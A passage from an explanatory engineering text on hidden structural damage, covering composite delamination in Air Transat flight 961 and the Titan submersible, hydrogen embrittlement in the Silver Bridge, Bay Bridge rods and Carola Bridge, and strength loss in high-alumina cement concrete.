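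EASA reports that fatigue lives vary widely even when a test is repeated, and that failures have occurred after holds as short as 2 seconds. Full-size tests can also mislead, because engineers spin the disc in a rig at one steady temperature. A disc in service warms and cools during each flight, which gives very different dwell results. According to a research summary published by REF, the British assessment of university research, modelling by Fionn Dunne and colleagues explained the difference. Universities write these summaries to show the value of their own work, so independent tests on other discs would be stronger evidence.

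How the cracks start is also less certain than the load-shedding account suggests. According to EASA, most dwell cracks in service parts and rig tests began at sites with microscopic pores, less than about 25 micrometres across. Some pores were clean, and others contained traces of potassium or calcium, which make a pore more likely to survive forging. Examiners reported no such fault in the flight 66 hub. Oxygen, which almost all titanium alloys contain, may also matter, but its role in dwell fatigue was still unclear in 2020.

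## Hidden damage in carbon-fibre structures

Carbon-fibre composites often break on the inside while the surface looks sound. Damage to a metal part is usually visible. A tool dropped on an aluminium panel leaves a dent, and most fatigue cracks start at a surface, although the one in flight 66's fan hub did not.

Carbon-fibre composites consist of thin sheets of carbon fibre, called plies, set in a plastic resin. The fibres are very strong along their length, so designers stack plies with the fibres running in several directions. Almost no fibres run from one ply to the next, so only resin holds the stack together. *Damage Resistance, Durability, and Damage Tolerance*, part of the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-17-3F, lists crack growth and corrosion as the main concerns in metal. For composites it adds delamination, in which the plies separate, and fibres broken by impact.

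### Why separated layers fail in compression

Delamination does little harm to a part under tension, because each layer still pulls its share of the load. Under compression, thin layers buckle. The bending stiffness of a strip of thickness t, for each unit of width, is

D = E t³ / 12

where E is the stiffness of the material. If the strip splits into n equal layers that slide freely over each other, their combined stiffness is

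n × E (t/n)³ / 12 = D / n²

A single split halfway through the thickness of a strip leaves it with a quarter of its original bending stiffness, although no fibre has broken. If the strip is slender, the load at which it buckles also falls to a quarter. Real delaminations usually cover only part of a panel, and the undamaged material around them helps hold the layers in place, so the loss is smaller.

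An impact can cause delamination because plies with different fibre directions bend differently, which shears the resin between them. The separated area is often much wider than the dent. Engineers call the result barely visible impact damage if an inspector could easily overlook it. To measure how much strength the plate loses, laboratories drop a weight with a rounded steel tip, 16 millimetres across, on a plate of 150 by 100 millimetres. The usual energy is 6.7 joules per millimetre of thickness, so a 5-millimetre plate receives about 33 joules, roughly the energy of a 3.4-kilogram tool dropped from one metre. The laboratories then compress the plate end to end until it breaks. Ordinary carbon-fibre and epoxy plates often fail at about half the load that an undamaged plate can carry, though plates with tougher resins do better.

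Blows from broad, soft objects can leave even less of a mark. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, pushed rubber bumpers, like those on airport ground vehicles, into large pieces of stiffened carbon-fibre fuselage. The skin flexed and sprang back, but the frames and brackets behind it could crack with little or no sign on the outside.

Inspections can also miss weak glued joints. An inspector can tap a panel and listen for a dull sound, or use ultrasound to find a gap. Neither method measures how strongly two surfaces stick together, so a weak bond can pass inspection if the surfaces are touching.

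### Certifying a structure that may already be damaged

Damage tolerance applies to composites too, but makers must allow for damage that inspectors never find. The FAA's *AC 20-107B* (2009), the main American guidance on composite aircraft structures, sorts damage into five categories. Limit load is the highest load expected in service, and ultimate load is limit load multiplied by the usual aircraft safety factor of 1.5.

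| Category | When people find the damage | Strength the structure must keep | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perhaps never | Ultimate load | Barely visible impact damage, small manufacturing flaws |
| 2 | At a planned inspection | Above limit load | Visible dents and gouges |
| 3 | Within a few flights | Limit load or close to it | Large, obvious damage |
| 4 | At once, because the crew know of the event | Enough to complete the flight | Bird strike, burst engine parts |
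| 5 | After someone reports an abnormal event | None set, because design rules don't cover it | Severe collision with a ground vehicle |

Category 1 damage may stay in the aircraft for its whole life, so it must not grow to a dangerous size. Manufacturers usually show this by putting flaws into test parts, applying many lifetimes' worth of loads in quick succession and checking that the flaws don't grow. With metal, engineers more often rely on inspection. The FAA also accepts composite damage that grows slowly or stops at a barrier, if the manufacturer can show that the growth is predictable. In a separate document, the FAA says it expects most composite designs to have several load paths and features that contain damage.

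Weak bonds need their own rule because inspectors cannot measure a bond's strength. If the failure of a glued joint could destroy the aircraft, the maker has three options. It can show that the structure survives with the joint open as far as the nearest barrier, load every finished part to prove its strength, or use an inspection method that reliably establishes the strength of each joint. No such method is available for routine use, so in practice makers have only the first two options.

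The reliability of the no-growth rule depends on the choice of test loads, because a flaw that does not grow under bending may grow under a load that nobody applied. Protection against Category 5 damage depends on the driver who hits an aircraft reporting it.

### Air Transat flight 961

On 6 March 2005, an Air Transat Airbus A310 with 271 people on board had just reached 35,000 feet on its way from Varadero, Cuba, to Québec. The crew heard a loud bang, and the aircraft began to yaw and roll from side to side. The motion faded as they descended. No cockpit warning indicated what had failed, so they returned to Varadero and landed. An inspection on the ground showed that most of the rudder was missing.

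The rudder's sides were sandwich panels, with carbon-fibre skins bonded to a honeycomb core. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A05F0047* describes how air sealed in such a core can damage it. As the aircraft climbs, the outside pressure falls and the trapped air pushes the skins outwards. At a pressure difference of 0.7 bar, as in the investigators' tests, the force is about 7 tonnes on every square metre.

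A good bond withstands this easily. Where the skin has already come loose, the pressure makes it bulge and peels it at the edge. For a round loose patch of radius a, under a pressure difference p, simple plate theory gives the energy available to peel each unit of new area as

G = p² a⁴ / (128 D)

where D is the bending stiffness of the skin. The patch grows once G exceeds the toughness of the bond. Doubling its width multiplies G by 16, so slow growth can suddenly turn into rapid failure. The rise is gentler in practice, because the trapped air loses pressure as the skin bulges or if the core leaks.

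The investigators saw this change from slow to sudden growth in a vacuum chamber. They tested eight panels made with patches of loose skin 10 to 25 centimetres across, and in four of them the patch grew steadily and then failed all at once. They also tested a piece of another Airbus rudder, in which hydraulic fluid had weakened the bond and 2,256 square centimetres of the inner skin had come loose. When the pressure fell to 0.44 bar, roughly that at 21,000 feet, the loose area almost doubled in an instant, and the burst damaged the chamber. This rudder had not failed in flight, probably because its core leaked air.

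Airbus had put a specimen of the rudder through three simulated lifetimes of 48,000 flights each, then added artificial damage and run a fourth. The damage did not grow, and the specimen then withstood 2.3 times limit load. But these tests applied only mechanical loads, such as bending. Airbus had not tested pressure cycles, which could peel off the skin, because the certification rules had not specifically required them.

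Older rudders of this family used a different material next to the honeycomb. It bonded poorly, and large areas of the inner skin came loose in service. On one aircraft, the damage stopped at a joint between the upper and lower halves of the side panel. By the time flight 961's rudder was built in 1991, Airbus had changed the bonding layer, which improved the bond, but was also making each side panel in one piece, without the joint that had stopped the damage on the older rudder.

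### What the investigators could and could not establish

The likely sequence began with a small area of damage that grew over many flights. On flight 961 it reached a critical size, and the skin burst away from the core with the bang the crew heard. The rudder lost much of its resistance to twisting, began to flutter as the Tacoma deck had, and broke up over about seven seconds.

Most of this is inference, because nearly all of the rudder was lost at sea. The flight recorder sampled sideways acceleration only four times a second, too slowly to capture the flutter. The cockpit recorder kept only 30 minutes of sound and had recorded over the event. But calculations showed that the rudder would flutter at the aircraft's speed if 5.6 square metres of skin were loose on one side and had kept less than 5 per cent of its stiffness, whereas an undamaged rudder would not. The calculated order in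 which the hinges would fail also matched the damage on the tail.

The investigators could not tell what started the damage. They found a 20-millimetre-wide strip on a surviving fragment where the inner skin seemed to have been pressed too lightly while the resin set. They also could not rule out a single damaging event, such as a lightning strike that had marked the top of the rudder in 1997, because that part of the rudder was missing.

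They thought a blunt impact was unlikely. Drop tests, including one with a very broad impactor, crushed the honeycomb or punctured the skin but never separated the skin from the honeycomb, and the damage in a crushed panel did not grow over 10,000 pressure cycles. The report formally rules out a blunt impact, which is more than a limited set of drop tests can support. The tests also don't contradict the San Diego experiments, which used skins stiffened by frames instead of honeycomb panels.

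Routine inspection was unlikely to find the damage. Every five years, mechanics tapped narrow strips along the edges of the rudder from the outside, which can miss a loose inner skin. This method had missed the loose inner skin on the other Airbus, although the loose area was more than five times the size at which the repair manual required immediate action.

After the accident, Airbus had airlines inspect 408 aircraft. Specialists also tested 24 rudders at about 2,000 points on each side, using a device that pulls on the skin and measures how far it moves, and found no loose skins. One of these rudders came from the aircraft of this type with the most flights, 34,384 compared with 13,444 for the accident aircraft. A flaw in the accident aircraft's rudder is therefore a more likely explanation than general ageing. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A06-05* called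 for an inspection programme that could find such damage early, and the board later rated the Canadian government's response fully satisfactory.

### The Titan's hull

The submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,840 metres deep. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way down, killing all five people on board. The hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with walls 5 inches thick and a titanium dome at each end. Deep-diving submersibles normally have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*.

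Water pressure at the wreck is nearly 380 times that of the atmosphere. This pressure compressed the hull, and delamination is most dangerous under compression. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) traces how OceanGate, which built and ran the Titan, tested its designs.

| Hull or model | Calculated collapse depth | Test result |
|---|---|---|
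| First design, one-third scale, 2016 | 13,200 m | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| Second design, one-third scale, July 2020 | 7,500 m | Imploded at 2,800 m |
| Second design, one-third scale, August 2020 | 7,500 m | Stopped at 2,500 m, close to failure |
| Final full-size hull, 2021 | 7,500 m | Survived 4,200 m, never tested to failure |

The calculations assumed perfect geometry and perfectly placed fibres. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre for the failures in 2020. It changed the process for the final hull, which its contractors built from five layers, each about an inch thick, cured one at a time and glued together. It did not build another scale model to test this process. The pressure test of the finished hull demonstrated a margin of only 4,200/3,840, or about 1.09, for a single dive to the Titanic. OceanGate had originally aimed for a safety factor of 2.25 and a life of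 10,000 dives.

Investigators later examined offcuts from the ends of the cylinder. The new process had not eliminated the wrinkles, and someone had ground several of them flat, cutting into the outer plies. The investigators also found pores between plies and gaps in the glue. The gaps were largest and most numerous where the wreckage had separated, between the first and second layers from the inside and between the third and fourth.

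Stiffness is proportional to the cube of thickness, so five one-inch layers acting together have a relative stiffness of 5³, or 125. If the innermost layer separates completely, the total falls to 1³ + 4³ = 65, about half. If there is also a complete separation between the third and fourth layers, it falls to 1³ + 2³ + 2³ = 17, or 14 per cent. These are worst cases. Rubbed glue and worn debris show that the inner separation existed before the implosion, but the NTSB could not determine how far the outer one extended by then.

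### The strain data after dive 80

On 15 July 2022, as the Titan was returning from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a boat on the surface heard a loud bang. Strain gauges, which measure how much a material stretches or shortens, recorded a sudden jump at about the same time. Staff told passengers that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. After looking at the data, OceanGate's chief executive told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

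OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB used the standard method of plotting it against depth, which determines the pressure on the hull. Up to dive 80, strain rose in a straight line with depth. On dives 81, 82 and 83, the line from some gauges was curved for roughly the first 500 metres and straight below that. A delamination that reached the end of the cylinder would produce this pattern, because the layers would move separately until the pressure squeezed them together. Crushed fibres should have changed the response at every depth. The strain data therefore contained a warning sign 11 months before the implosion.

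The Titan also had acoustic sensors, meant to warn the pilot of small cracks forming. During a dive, 30 sounds above a set level triggered a yellow warning and 50 triggered a red one. OceanGate had based these limits on its earlier hulls and models, which were made by different methods and had different flaws. Three of the eight sensors recorded no events on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive. The system never gave a signal that would have led OceanGate to retire the hull.

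The damage from dive 80 was not enough to destroy the Titan by itself, since the submersible reached the Titanic twice more that month. The NTSB saw no further change in the strain data up to dive 83 and concluded that something weakened the hull further before the final dive. OceanGate had left the Titan outdoors during a Newfoundland winter, when water inside the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 it also towed the Titan about 2,900 nautical miles behind a ship instead of carrying it on deck. The data from the last dive did not survive, so neither explanation can be checked.

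The Transportation Safety Board of Canada instead thinks damage probably built up with every dive. The strain record doesn't show this after dive 80, but gauges at eight positions could have missed slow growth elsewhere. The exact starting point is also uncertain. gCaptain reports that the US Coast Guard identified the glued joint at the forward end and the carbon fibre close to it as the two candidates.

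### Unknown mechanisms and ignored warnings

OceanGate encountered a known failure mechanism. In 2019, after people on board had heard cracking on several dives, its first full-size hull developed a crack that had started from a delamination. Researchers had been publishing on how delaminated structures buckle since at least the 1990s. But nobody knew how a thick hull of five glued layers would weaken over repeated dives, or what it would sound like before it failed. OceanGate could have found out by testing scale models to destruction, as it had done with its earlier designs.

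People had also warned OceanGate. In 2018 dozens of submersible industry specialists signed a letter expressing "unanimous concern" about the project. They never formally sent it, but the chief executive received it. The director of engineering refused to approve the 2019 expedition in the cracked hull and lost his job soon afterwards. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the deaths preventable and finds that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns.

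Flight 961 is a better example of a gap in engineering knowledge. Airbus carried out the tests that regulators required, and the aircraft's maintenance followed the approved programme. Engineers knew that skins could come loose and that air pressure falls with altitude, but the certification programme did not cover their combined effect.

### The record of composite airliners

No classification society or government had approved the Titan, so its loss is poor evidence about certified aircraft. The Boeing 787, the first large airliner with a mostly carbon-fibre fuselage, entered service in 2011, and the Airbus A350 followed in 2015. Airlines have put well over 1,500 787s and A350s into service, and none is known to have been lost because its composite fuselage failed. The 787's first fatal crash, in India in June 2025, happened after both engines lost their fuel supply.

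This record is strong evidence that hidden damage does not make composite airliners unsafe. Ground vehicles, hail and dropped tools must have struck these aircraft many times, and the margins for undetected damage have evidently been large enough. Manufacturers also had decades of experience with composite rudders and tails before they built whole fuselages, which fits the sociologist John Downer's view that airliners are reliable largely because their designs change slowly. The main gap in the record is how the bonded joints age. There is little direct evidence of this yet, because the oldest 787s in service have flown for about 15 years, half the usual design life of an airliner.

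## Hydrogen and stress corrosion cracking in high-strength steel

High-strength steel can also hide serious damage. It can carry a steady load within its rated strength for days or decades and then snap. The usual cause is hydrogen. *Hydrogen trapping in sub-stoichiometric niobium and vanadium carbide precipitates in high-strength steels* (2025) notes that parts per million can be enough to weaken a strong steel drastically, and that stronger steels are often more susceptible. The effect has been known since at least 1875, when W. H. Johnson told the Royal Society that iron became brittle after a few minutes in acid and slowly recovered afterwards.

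### How hydrogen enters steel and where it gathers

When steel corrodes in water or a manufacturer cleans it in acid, the reaction releases hydrogen atoms at the surface. Many pair up and bubble away as gas, but single atoms are small enough to slip between the iron atoms. Zinc coatings meant to prevent rust can keep hydrogen in the steel and add more. In hot-dip galvanizing, the heat of the molten zinc can free hydrogen held in the metal, which the coating then seals in. Zinc protects steel by corroding in its place, but wherever the coating has a gap, that reaction deposits hydrogen on the bare steel.

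Hydrogen can enter steel that carries no load. Once the steel is under tension, the atoms drift towards places where the tension has pulled the iron atoms slightly apart, such as the root of a screw thread or the metal just ahead of a crack. At equilibrium

c = c₀ exp(σV / RT)

where c is the concentration at the stressed point and c₀ the concentration in unstressed metal. σ is the average tension in all three directions, V is the space that hydrogen takes up in iron (about 2 cubic centimetres per mole), R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. Just ahead of a crack, σ can reach roughly 2.5 times the yield stress before the metal gives way. At room temperature, the formula then gives 2.7 times the normal concentration for a steel that yields at 500 megapascals (MPa), and 7.5 times for one that yields at 1,000 MPa.

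That is one reason stronger steels are more prone to cracking. They also tend to be less tough, and designers choose them to carry higher stresses.

Fracture is delayed because hydrogen takes time to diffuse through the steel. It takes about x²/D to spread a distance x, where D is the diffusion coefficient. With D at 10⁻¹¹ square metres per second, a plausible value for a strong steel, hydrogen needs a little over a day to travel 1 millimetre and nearly four months to travel 1 centimetre. Corrosion may also take years to supply enough hydrogen.

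### What hydrogen does to the metal

Researchers have not settled how hydrogen makes steel brittle. One proposal, hydrogen-enhanced decohesion, is that hydrogen weakens the bonds between iron atoms until they pull apart. Two other proposals involve dislocations, line-shaped faults in the pattern of atoms. Metal bends when dislocations slide through it. In hydrogen-enhanced localised plasticity, hydrogen makes them slide more easily, so damage builds up quickly in small areas. In adsorption-induced dislocation emission, hydrogen on the surface of a crack helps new dislocations form at the crack's tip.

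*Laser Shock Peening in Hydrogen Environments* (2026) describes a growing view that these processes can occur together. *The link between Microstructural Heterogeneity, Diffusivity, and Hydrogen Embrittlement* (2025) suggests that one may even cause another. Hydrogen could speed dislocations towards the boundary between two grains, where they pile up and help split it. How much each process contributes seems to depend on the steel's fine structure, the local stress and the distribution of hydrogen, all of which are hard to measure at a crack tip. A 2015 paper was titled *Hydrogen Embrittlement Understood*, but *HERB* (2026) still proposes a common framework for evaluating the mechanisms.

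### When a small crack becomes dangerous

Stress corrosion cracking, which affects many metals, is the growth of cracks under the combined effect of steady tension and a corrosive environment. In high-strength steels at ordinary temperatures, hydrogen produced by the corrosion usually causes the cracking, so the term overlaps with hydrogen embrittlement.

Engineers describe the severity of a crack by its stress intensity, K. For a shallow crack of depth a at the edge of a part under stress σ,

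K = 1.12 σ √(πa)

A part breaks at once when K reaches the steel's fracture toughness. In a corrosive environment, a crack can also grow slowly at a much lower K, but it does not measurably grow below a limit called the threshold stress intensity. This threshold depends on both the steel and the environment, and it generally falls as the steel's strength rises.

Rearranging the formula gives the depth at which a crack breaks the part:

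a = (1/π) × (toughness / 1.12σ)²

The toughness values in this example are illustrative. The stresses in the second and third rows are the working stress and elastic limit that Penn State's *Silver Bridge Point Pleasant Collapse* gives for the bridge's steel.

| Steel and stress | Toughness (MPa√m) | Critical crack depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steel at 172 MPa | 100 | 85 mm |
| Stronger steel at 345 MPa | 50 | 5.3 mm |
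| The same stronger steel beside a hole, at 517 MPa | 50 | 2.4 mm |

Doubling the stress and halving the toughness makes the critical crack 16 times shallower. An inspector could easily miss a 2.4-millimetre crack, but hardly an 85-millimetre one. If the threshold for the stronger steel were 20 MPa√m, a flaw 0.4 millimetres deep beside the hole could start to grow.

### The Silver Bridge

The Silver Bridge carried a highway over the Ohio River between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and Kanauga, Ohio. Its deck hung from chains of steel eyebars, long bars with a hole at each end for a connecting pin. The makers had heat-treated the bars to an ultimate strength of 105,000 pounds per square inch. According to Penn State, such material had only recently become available.

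At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, the entire Silver Bridge fell within about a minute, killing 46 people. NTSB's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge* traces the collapse to eyebar 330, near the top of the Ohio tower. The lower side of its eye snapped, then the upper side tore, and the neighbouring bar slipped off the pin. Each link had only two bars, so the chain parted. The towers stood on rockers and toppled once the chain had gone. David Steinman had used four bars per link on an earlier eyebar bridge at Florianópolis in Brazil, according to UNC Charlotte.

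John Bennett of the National Bureau of Standards visited the wreckage of the Point Pleasant Bridge in January 1968. In the bureau's *Report on Metallurgical Examination and Mechanical Tests of Material*, he recalls seeing only one fracture he considered of primary importance. Bennett and Mindlin (1973), in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge*, concluded that a stress corrosion crack had grown to a depth of an eighth of an inch (3.2 mm) in 40 years. A crack of that depth was enough to break the rest of a 16-square-inch section because the local stress was high and the steel was not very tough.

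The NTSB attributed the crack to stress corrosion acting together with corrosion fatigue, which is fatigue in a corrosive environment. No inspection method of the time could have detected the crack without taking the joint apart.

The NTSB concluded that in 1927, when engineers designed the bridge, nobody knew that stress corrosion or corrosion fatigue occurred in this class of bridge steel under ordinary rural conditions. This does not rule out that the same processes were known in other metals and harsher environments. The designers had a new steel and no experience of how it would age outdoors. The NTSB adopted its findings in December 1970, three years after the collapse, and urged the government to apply bridge safety requirements to every highway bridge in the country.

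### Three cases after the mechanism was well known

| Structure | Parts affected | Time to fracture | Finding | Open or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, 2013 | 32 of 96 anchor rods | 3 to 10 days after tightening | Hydrogen embrittlement | Source of the hydrogen; safety of the remaining rods |
| Leadenhall Building, London, 2014–15 | 3 of about 3,000 bolts | Roughly 1 to 2 years after the steelwork | Hydrogen embrittlement in certain bolts | Source of the hydrogen |
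| Carola Bridge, Dresden, 2024 | Steel wires in one of three parallel decks | More than 50 years after construction | Stress corrosion cracks, then fatigue | Relative importance of the two |

#### The Bay Bridge rods

California replaced the eastern half of the Bay Bridge after an earthquake damaged it in 1989. On one pier of the new suspension span, 96 steel rods, each 3 inches thick, held down two shear keys, devices that limit the deck's movement in an earthquake. The contractor tightened the rods in the first days of March 2013 to about 70 per cent of their specified minimum strength. By 14 March, 32 had broken. Caltrans, the state transport department, then reduced the tension in the others.

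The Toll Bridge Program Oversight Committee's *Report on the A354 Grade BD High-Strength Steel Rods* (2013) attributed the rod failures to hydrogen that was already in the steel when workers tightened the rods. It relied on metallurgists who had examined two broken rods and found that the steel met the basic requirements of its standard but was uneven, hard near the surface and low in toughness.

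Two materials engineers, Chung and Thomas, soon challenged this account in a review for the state senate, *High Strength Steel Anchor Rod Problems on the New Bay Bridge* (2013). They pointed out that all 32 broken rods had failed in their bottom threads. If manufacturing had left the harmful hydrogen in the steel, the top threads should have been at risk too. The rods had stood for almost five years in ducts where rainwater collected, and Chung and Thomas argued that corrosion in this water had supplied the hydrogen.

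Caltrans' *Evaluation of the ASTM A354 Grade BD Rods* (2014) reached the same conclusion after a large test programme. Engineers put full-size rods in salt water and raised the load in steps, holding most steps for 48 hours to give hydrogen time to move. *Hydrogen embrittlement testing and results of full-size ASTM A354 grade BD rods* gives the results. Loads are fractions of the specified minimum strength. The threshold here is the last load a rod held without signs of cracking.

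| Rods | Impact toughness (foot-pounds) | Lowest threshold in salt water | Load on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2008, the group that broke | 14–15 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Made in 2010, same pier | 37–38 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Replacements made in 2013 | 47–48 | 0.85, the limit of the test | 0.70 |

Two more of the 2008 rods went through the same steps in dry air. Neither broke until engineers deliberately pulled them apart, at 1.15 times the specified strength. One weakness of the dry test is that hydrogen left over from manufacturing could have escaped by then, as it did from Johnson's iron. But it also had almost five years to escape before the rods on the bridge broke. The tests and the position of the fractures together make a strong case that the hydrogen came from water.

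The rods that broke and the 2010 rods were about equally hard near the surface, so hardness, the usual warning sign, did not distinguish them. Caltrans linked the difference in performance to toughness, although Chung and Thomas had argued that low toughness has no significant effect on how hydrogen cracks start or grow. The zinc coatings also differed chemically, which the test paper gives as another possible cause.

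Caltrans concluded that all the remaining rods of this type were safe. However, the lowest threshold for the 2010 rods is only 7 per cent above their load, and engineers tested four of the 192. The tests used salt water, which is harsher than the conditions the rods should meet, and Caltrans added further protection against moisture. *Validity of Caltrans' Environmental Hydrogen Embrittlement Tests on Grade BD Anchor Rods* still disputes both the test methods and the interpretation of the results.

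Inspectors later found water around rods at the base of the tower, which has more than 400 of them. During the investigation, ENR reported that one rod had fractured with features typical of hydrogen embrittlement. Caltrans lists the sustained load on those rods as no more than 0.48. If hydrogen broke a rod at that load, tests lasting about 24 days may give thresholds that are too high for decades of service. But the inspectors also found stripped threads, so the load on an individual rod is uncertain. Chung and Thomas had warned that no accelerated test can fully reproduce long-term corrosion, and that no model reliably predicts when such failures will occur.

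#### The Leadenhall bolts

In late 2014, two bolts as thick as an arm broke on London's new Leadenhall Building, nicknamed the Cheesegrater, and part of one fell into the street. *Steel bolts break on Cheesegrater tower* (Construction Enquirer, 2014) reported that the bolts were believed to have come from the fifth and fifteenth floors. A third bolt had broken by January 2015, but a safety tether caught it, according to *Third bolt fractures on Richard Rogers' Cheesegrater skyscraper* (Dezeen).

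The main contractor, Laing O'Rourke, and the building's structural engineers, Arup, tested broken and unbroken bolts. The Construction Index's *Cheesegrater bolts to be replaced* reports that they found hydrogen embrittlement limited to certain bolts, with no harm to the building's structural integrity. The owner, British Land, described the problem as a crack growth mechanism within the bolt material, which does not establish whether the hydrogen came from manufacturing or from the weather. Fastener + Fixing's *Cheesegrater bolt replacements to cost GB£6 million* (2015) reports that the steel contractor set aside £6 million to replace every bolt at risk.

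#### The Carola Bridge

Part of Dresden's Carola Bridge fell into the Elbe at 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024. No traffic was on it, and nobody was hurt. The bridge opened in 1971 and was made of prestressed concrete. Builders run steel wires through ducts in the concrete and tighten them, which squeezes the concrete and helps it carry loads. They then fill the ducts with grout to protect the wires.

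The city's expert report, *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), finds that hydrogen-induced stress corrosion had cracked the wires, most probably during construction, when some of them lay in ungrouted ducts for a long time. Slides by the lead investigator, Marx (2025), show traces of mortar on the fracture surfaces. This is good evidence that the cracks date from construction, because the mortar could only have entered cracks that were already open when workers grouted the ducts. Over the following decades, fatigue lengthened the cracks and wires broke until too few remained to carry the load.

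The report calls stress corrosion the sole cause, while Deutsches Ingenieurblatt (2025) calls it the main cause, made worse by fatigue, but both describe the same sequence of events. MKP's *Vorläufige Erkenntnisse zur Ursache und Hergang des Teileinsturzes der Carolabrücke* (2024), an interim report by the investigating firm, had already identified the steel in the wires as a type vulnerable to this kind of cracking.

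Engineers had known about the danger and had assessed the bridge for it according to the rules. They had also considered whether the bridge would give warning before it failed. Broken wires often cause visible cracks in the concrete, but the surface of this bridge gave no cause for alarm. According to the expert report, no visible cracks formed because the critical section was already heavily loaded and cross-beams passed load to the neighbouring decks. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) describe how the other two decks stayed up for a time while engineers used acoustic sensors to detect further deterioration. Prosecutors closed their investigation in July 2026, and n-tv's *Mit Hammer und Gehör* (2026) reports especially strict checks on other bridges from the East German era.

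### Why a well-known mechanism still surprises

Hydrogen cracking requires a susceptible steel, enough hydrogen and enough tension at the same time. Each condition can be acceptable alone, and different people often make the decisions that determine these conditions.

The Bay Bridge's structural designers chose strong rods to resist a large earthquake, and Caltrans' rules required galvanizing or equivalent protection near the sea. The designers and Caltrans both knew in 2003 that hot-dip galvanizing could cause embrittlement, so they first specified a cooler, mechanical method of applying the zinc. A bidder then said that the largest rods could not be coated that way. The team switched to hot-dipping, with dry blasting instead of acid to clean the steel. They were reassured by another Californian bridge that had used similar rods without apparent trouble, although those rods were only snug-tight.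 The oversight committee found that nobody reconsidered the choice of steel after the coating changed. The construction staff tested only rods up to 1.5 inches thick for embrittlement, and delays then left the untested 3-inch rods standing in water.

The conventional safety factor did not reveal the problem. The rods carried 0.70 of their specified strength, a margin of 1/0.70, or 1.43. But their threshold in salt water was only 0.65 of specified strength, which made the margin there 0.65/0.70, or 0.93, less than 1. According to BAMC, a consultant who searched for other bridges with galvanized 3-inch rods at this tension found only one, the Hood Canal Floating Bridge in Washington State. Engineers were familiar with each of these features but had hardly any experience with the combination.

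A successful fix may not show which change mattered most. The 2013 replacement rods passed the salt-water test with and without zinc. Their makers used a different, tougher alloy, but the rods may also have had softer surfaces, and the test could not separate the two effects.

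## Concretes that weakened decades after construction

Hydrogen broke the Bay Bridge rods within days of tightening, but damage in concrete can take decades to appear. In the usual acceptance test, builders fill small moulds with the same mix as the structure, and a laboratory crushes the hardened samples 28 days later. The method suits ordinary Portland cement, made from limestone and clay, because its concrete normally gains strength for years afterwards. But the test can miss a reaction that takes ten years to do harm, because the reaction has barely begun by then.

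High-alumina cement (HAC) is the clearest example. Manufacturers make it from limestone and bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Concrete made with it gains most of its strength in about a day, so factories could produce beams quickly. From the 1950s, British builders used it widely in precast floor and roof beams.

### How high-alumina cement loses strength

When HAC hardens at ordinary temperatures, it mainly forms hexagonal crystals that chemists write as CAH₁₀. C stands for calcium oxide, A for aluminium oxide and H for water. These crystals are unstable at room temperature. They slowly turn into cubic crystals, C₃AH₆, and a mineral called gibbsite, AH₃, in a process known as conversion:

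3 CAH₁₀ → C₃AH₆ + 2 AH₃ + 18 H

The new crystals are much denser than CAH₁₀. *Effect of Elevated Temperatures on Compressive Strength, Pulse Velocity and Conversion* (Quon and Malhotra, 1977) gives specific gravities of 1.72 for CAH₁₀, 2.53 for C₃AH₆ and 2.44 for gibbsite, so a kilogram of CAH₁₀ fills 581 cubic centimetres, and the solids it turns into fill only 273. The rest of the mass becomes water. The beam keeps its outer dimensions, so the lost volume, 53 per cent of the original crystals' volume, becomes pores. According to the Texas Department of Transportation, conversion can cut concrete's strength by half or more and can take from hours to many years.

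Temperature largely determines how fast these concretes weaken. Quon and Malhotra made 243 concrete cylinders with three ratios of water to cement, kept them at 18 °C for a day and then stored them at various temperatures.

| Storage temperature | Conversion early on | Conversion at 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | About 15% at 1 day | Mostly little changed, 37% in one case |
| 30 °C | 20–24% by 28 days | 56–72% |
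| 38 °C | Generally under 20% at 7 days | 67–85% in the wettest mix |
| 66 °C | 66–76% at 2 days | About 80% |

At 66 °C, strength fell by the second day to between 35 and 58 per cent of its one-day value, then recovered to about 90 per cent by 28 days. Adam Neville, a British engineering professor, had suggested that such recoveries happen because cement that has not yet reacted combines with water and fills some of the pores. Because of this recovery and the effect of the original mix, the degree of conversion did not indicate how strong a sample was.

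Extra water in the mix increases the loss of strength. Quon and Malhotra cite tests by Teychenné in which concrete stored in water at 18 °C kept converting for at least eight and a half years. It lost strength only if the mix had contained more than 0.45 kilograms of water per kilogram of cement.

A 28-day test can measure high-alumina cement (HAC) concrete when it is near its peak strength. *Corrosion Resistance of Calcium Aluminate Cement Concrete Exposed to a Chloride Environment* reports that HAC concrete kept at 20 °C was stronger at 28 days than at 7, but had weakened by day 56.

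### The roof failures of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973 the roof of the assembly hall at Camden Girls' School in London collapsed. Cooper reports in *Collapse of Roofs* that the hall was empty. On 8 February 1974 a beam fell from the roof over the swimming pool at the Sir John Cass School in Stepney, east London, and another fell later. Bensted (2009) counts three collapses of high-alumina cement (HAC) structures in Britain in those two years.

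The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated the Stepney failure and confirmed that the concrete had lost strength. The reasons were not yet apparent, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the record of Parliament. In May 1975 the minister Gerald Kaufman explained that conversion had weakened the beams and that a chemical attack on the converted concrete had weakened them further (Hansard, 1975). BRE also found serious weakening in the school's gymnasium roof, where the air was cooler and drier, so the damage was not confined to the warm, damp conditions of a pool.

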